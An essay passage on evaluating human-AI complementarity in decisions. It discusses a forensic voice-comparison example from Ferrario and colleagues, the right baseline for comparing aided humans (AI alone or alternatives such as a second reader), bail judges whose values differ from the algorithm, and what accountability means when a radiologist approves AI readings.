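Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares voice recordings. An examiner and a speaker-recognition tool are both accurate and usually agree, so working together adds little accuracy. Each additional round of checking takes up scarce time, has to withstand cross-examination, and delays other cases. They think the laboratory can be highly reliable without seeking that small gain. They also advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations would then optimise for a yes-or-no result and neglect the rest.

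The argument about the perfect AI is convincing, but it supports automation at least as much as it supports a broader standard, because if the person adds nothing, their involvement still has to be justified. The broader standard also doesn't fix how much each kind of evidence counts. Ferrario and colleagues say this depends on the setting, which is reasonable, but a hospital could then point to its training courses and audits while its aided doctors miss more tumours than the AI alone would. Reporting how the aided doctors compare with the AI alone makes that harder to hide.

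The AI alone is sometimes the wrong comparison. Even where the law allows full automation, the AI may be unable to do part of the job, such as examining the patient. The ground truth may also leave out something important. A bail algorithm can predict crime, but it can't determine how many people a court should detain to prevent one crime, and a judge who disagrees with its recommendation may give more weight to liberty. Scoring that judge only on arrests would count a difference in values as a mistake. In such cases, the fair comparison is with what the organisation could do instead, such as having a second doctor read the scan or sending only the uncertain cases to a person.

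Accountability is a weaker reason to ignore the AI's score. People often want a human to be responsible for a decision so that someone can notice and correct a mistake. A radiologist who approves every AI reading unchanged is formally responsible but corrects nothing. The cases where the AI was wrong show whether the radiologist corrects it, and the cases where it was right show how many right answers the radiologist changes to wrong ones.
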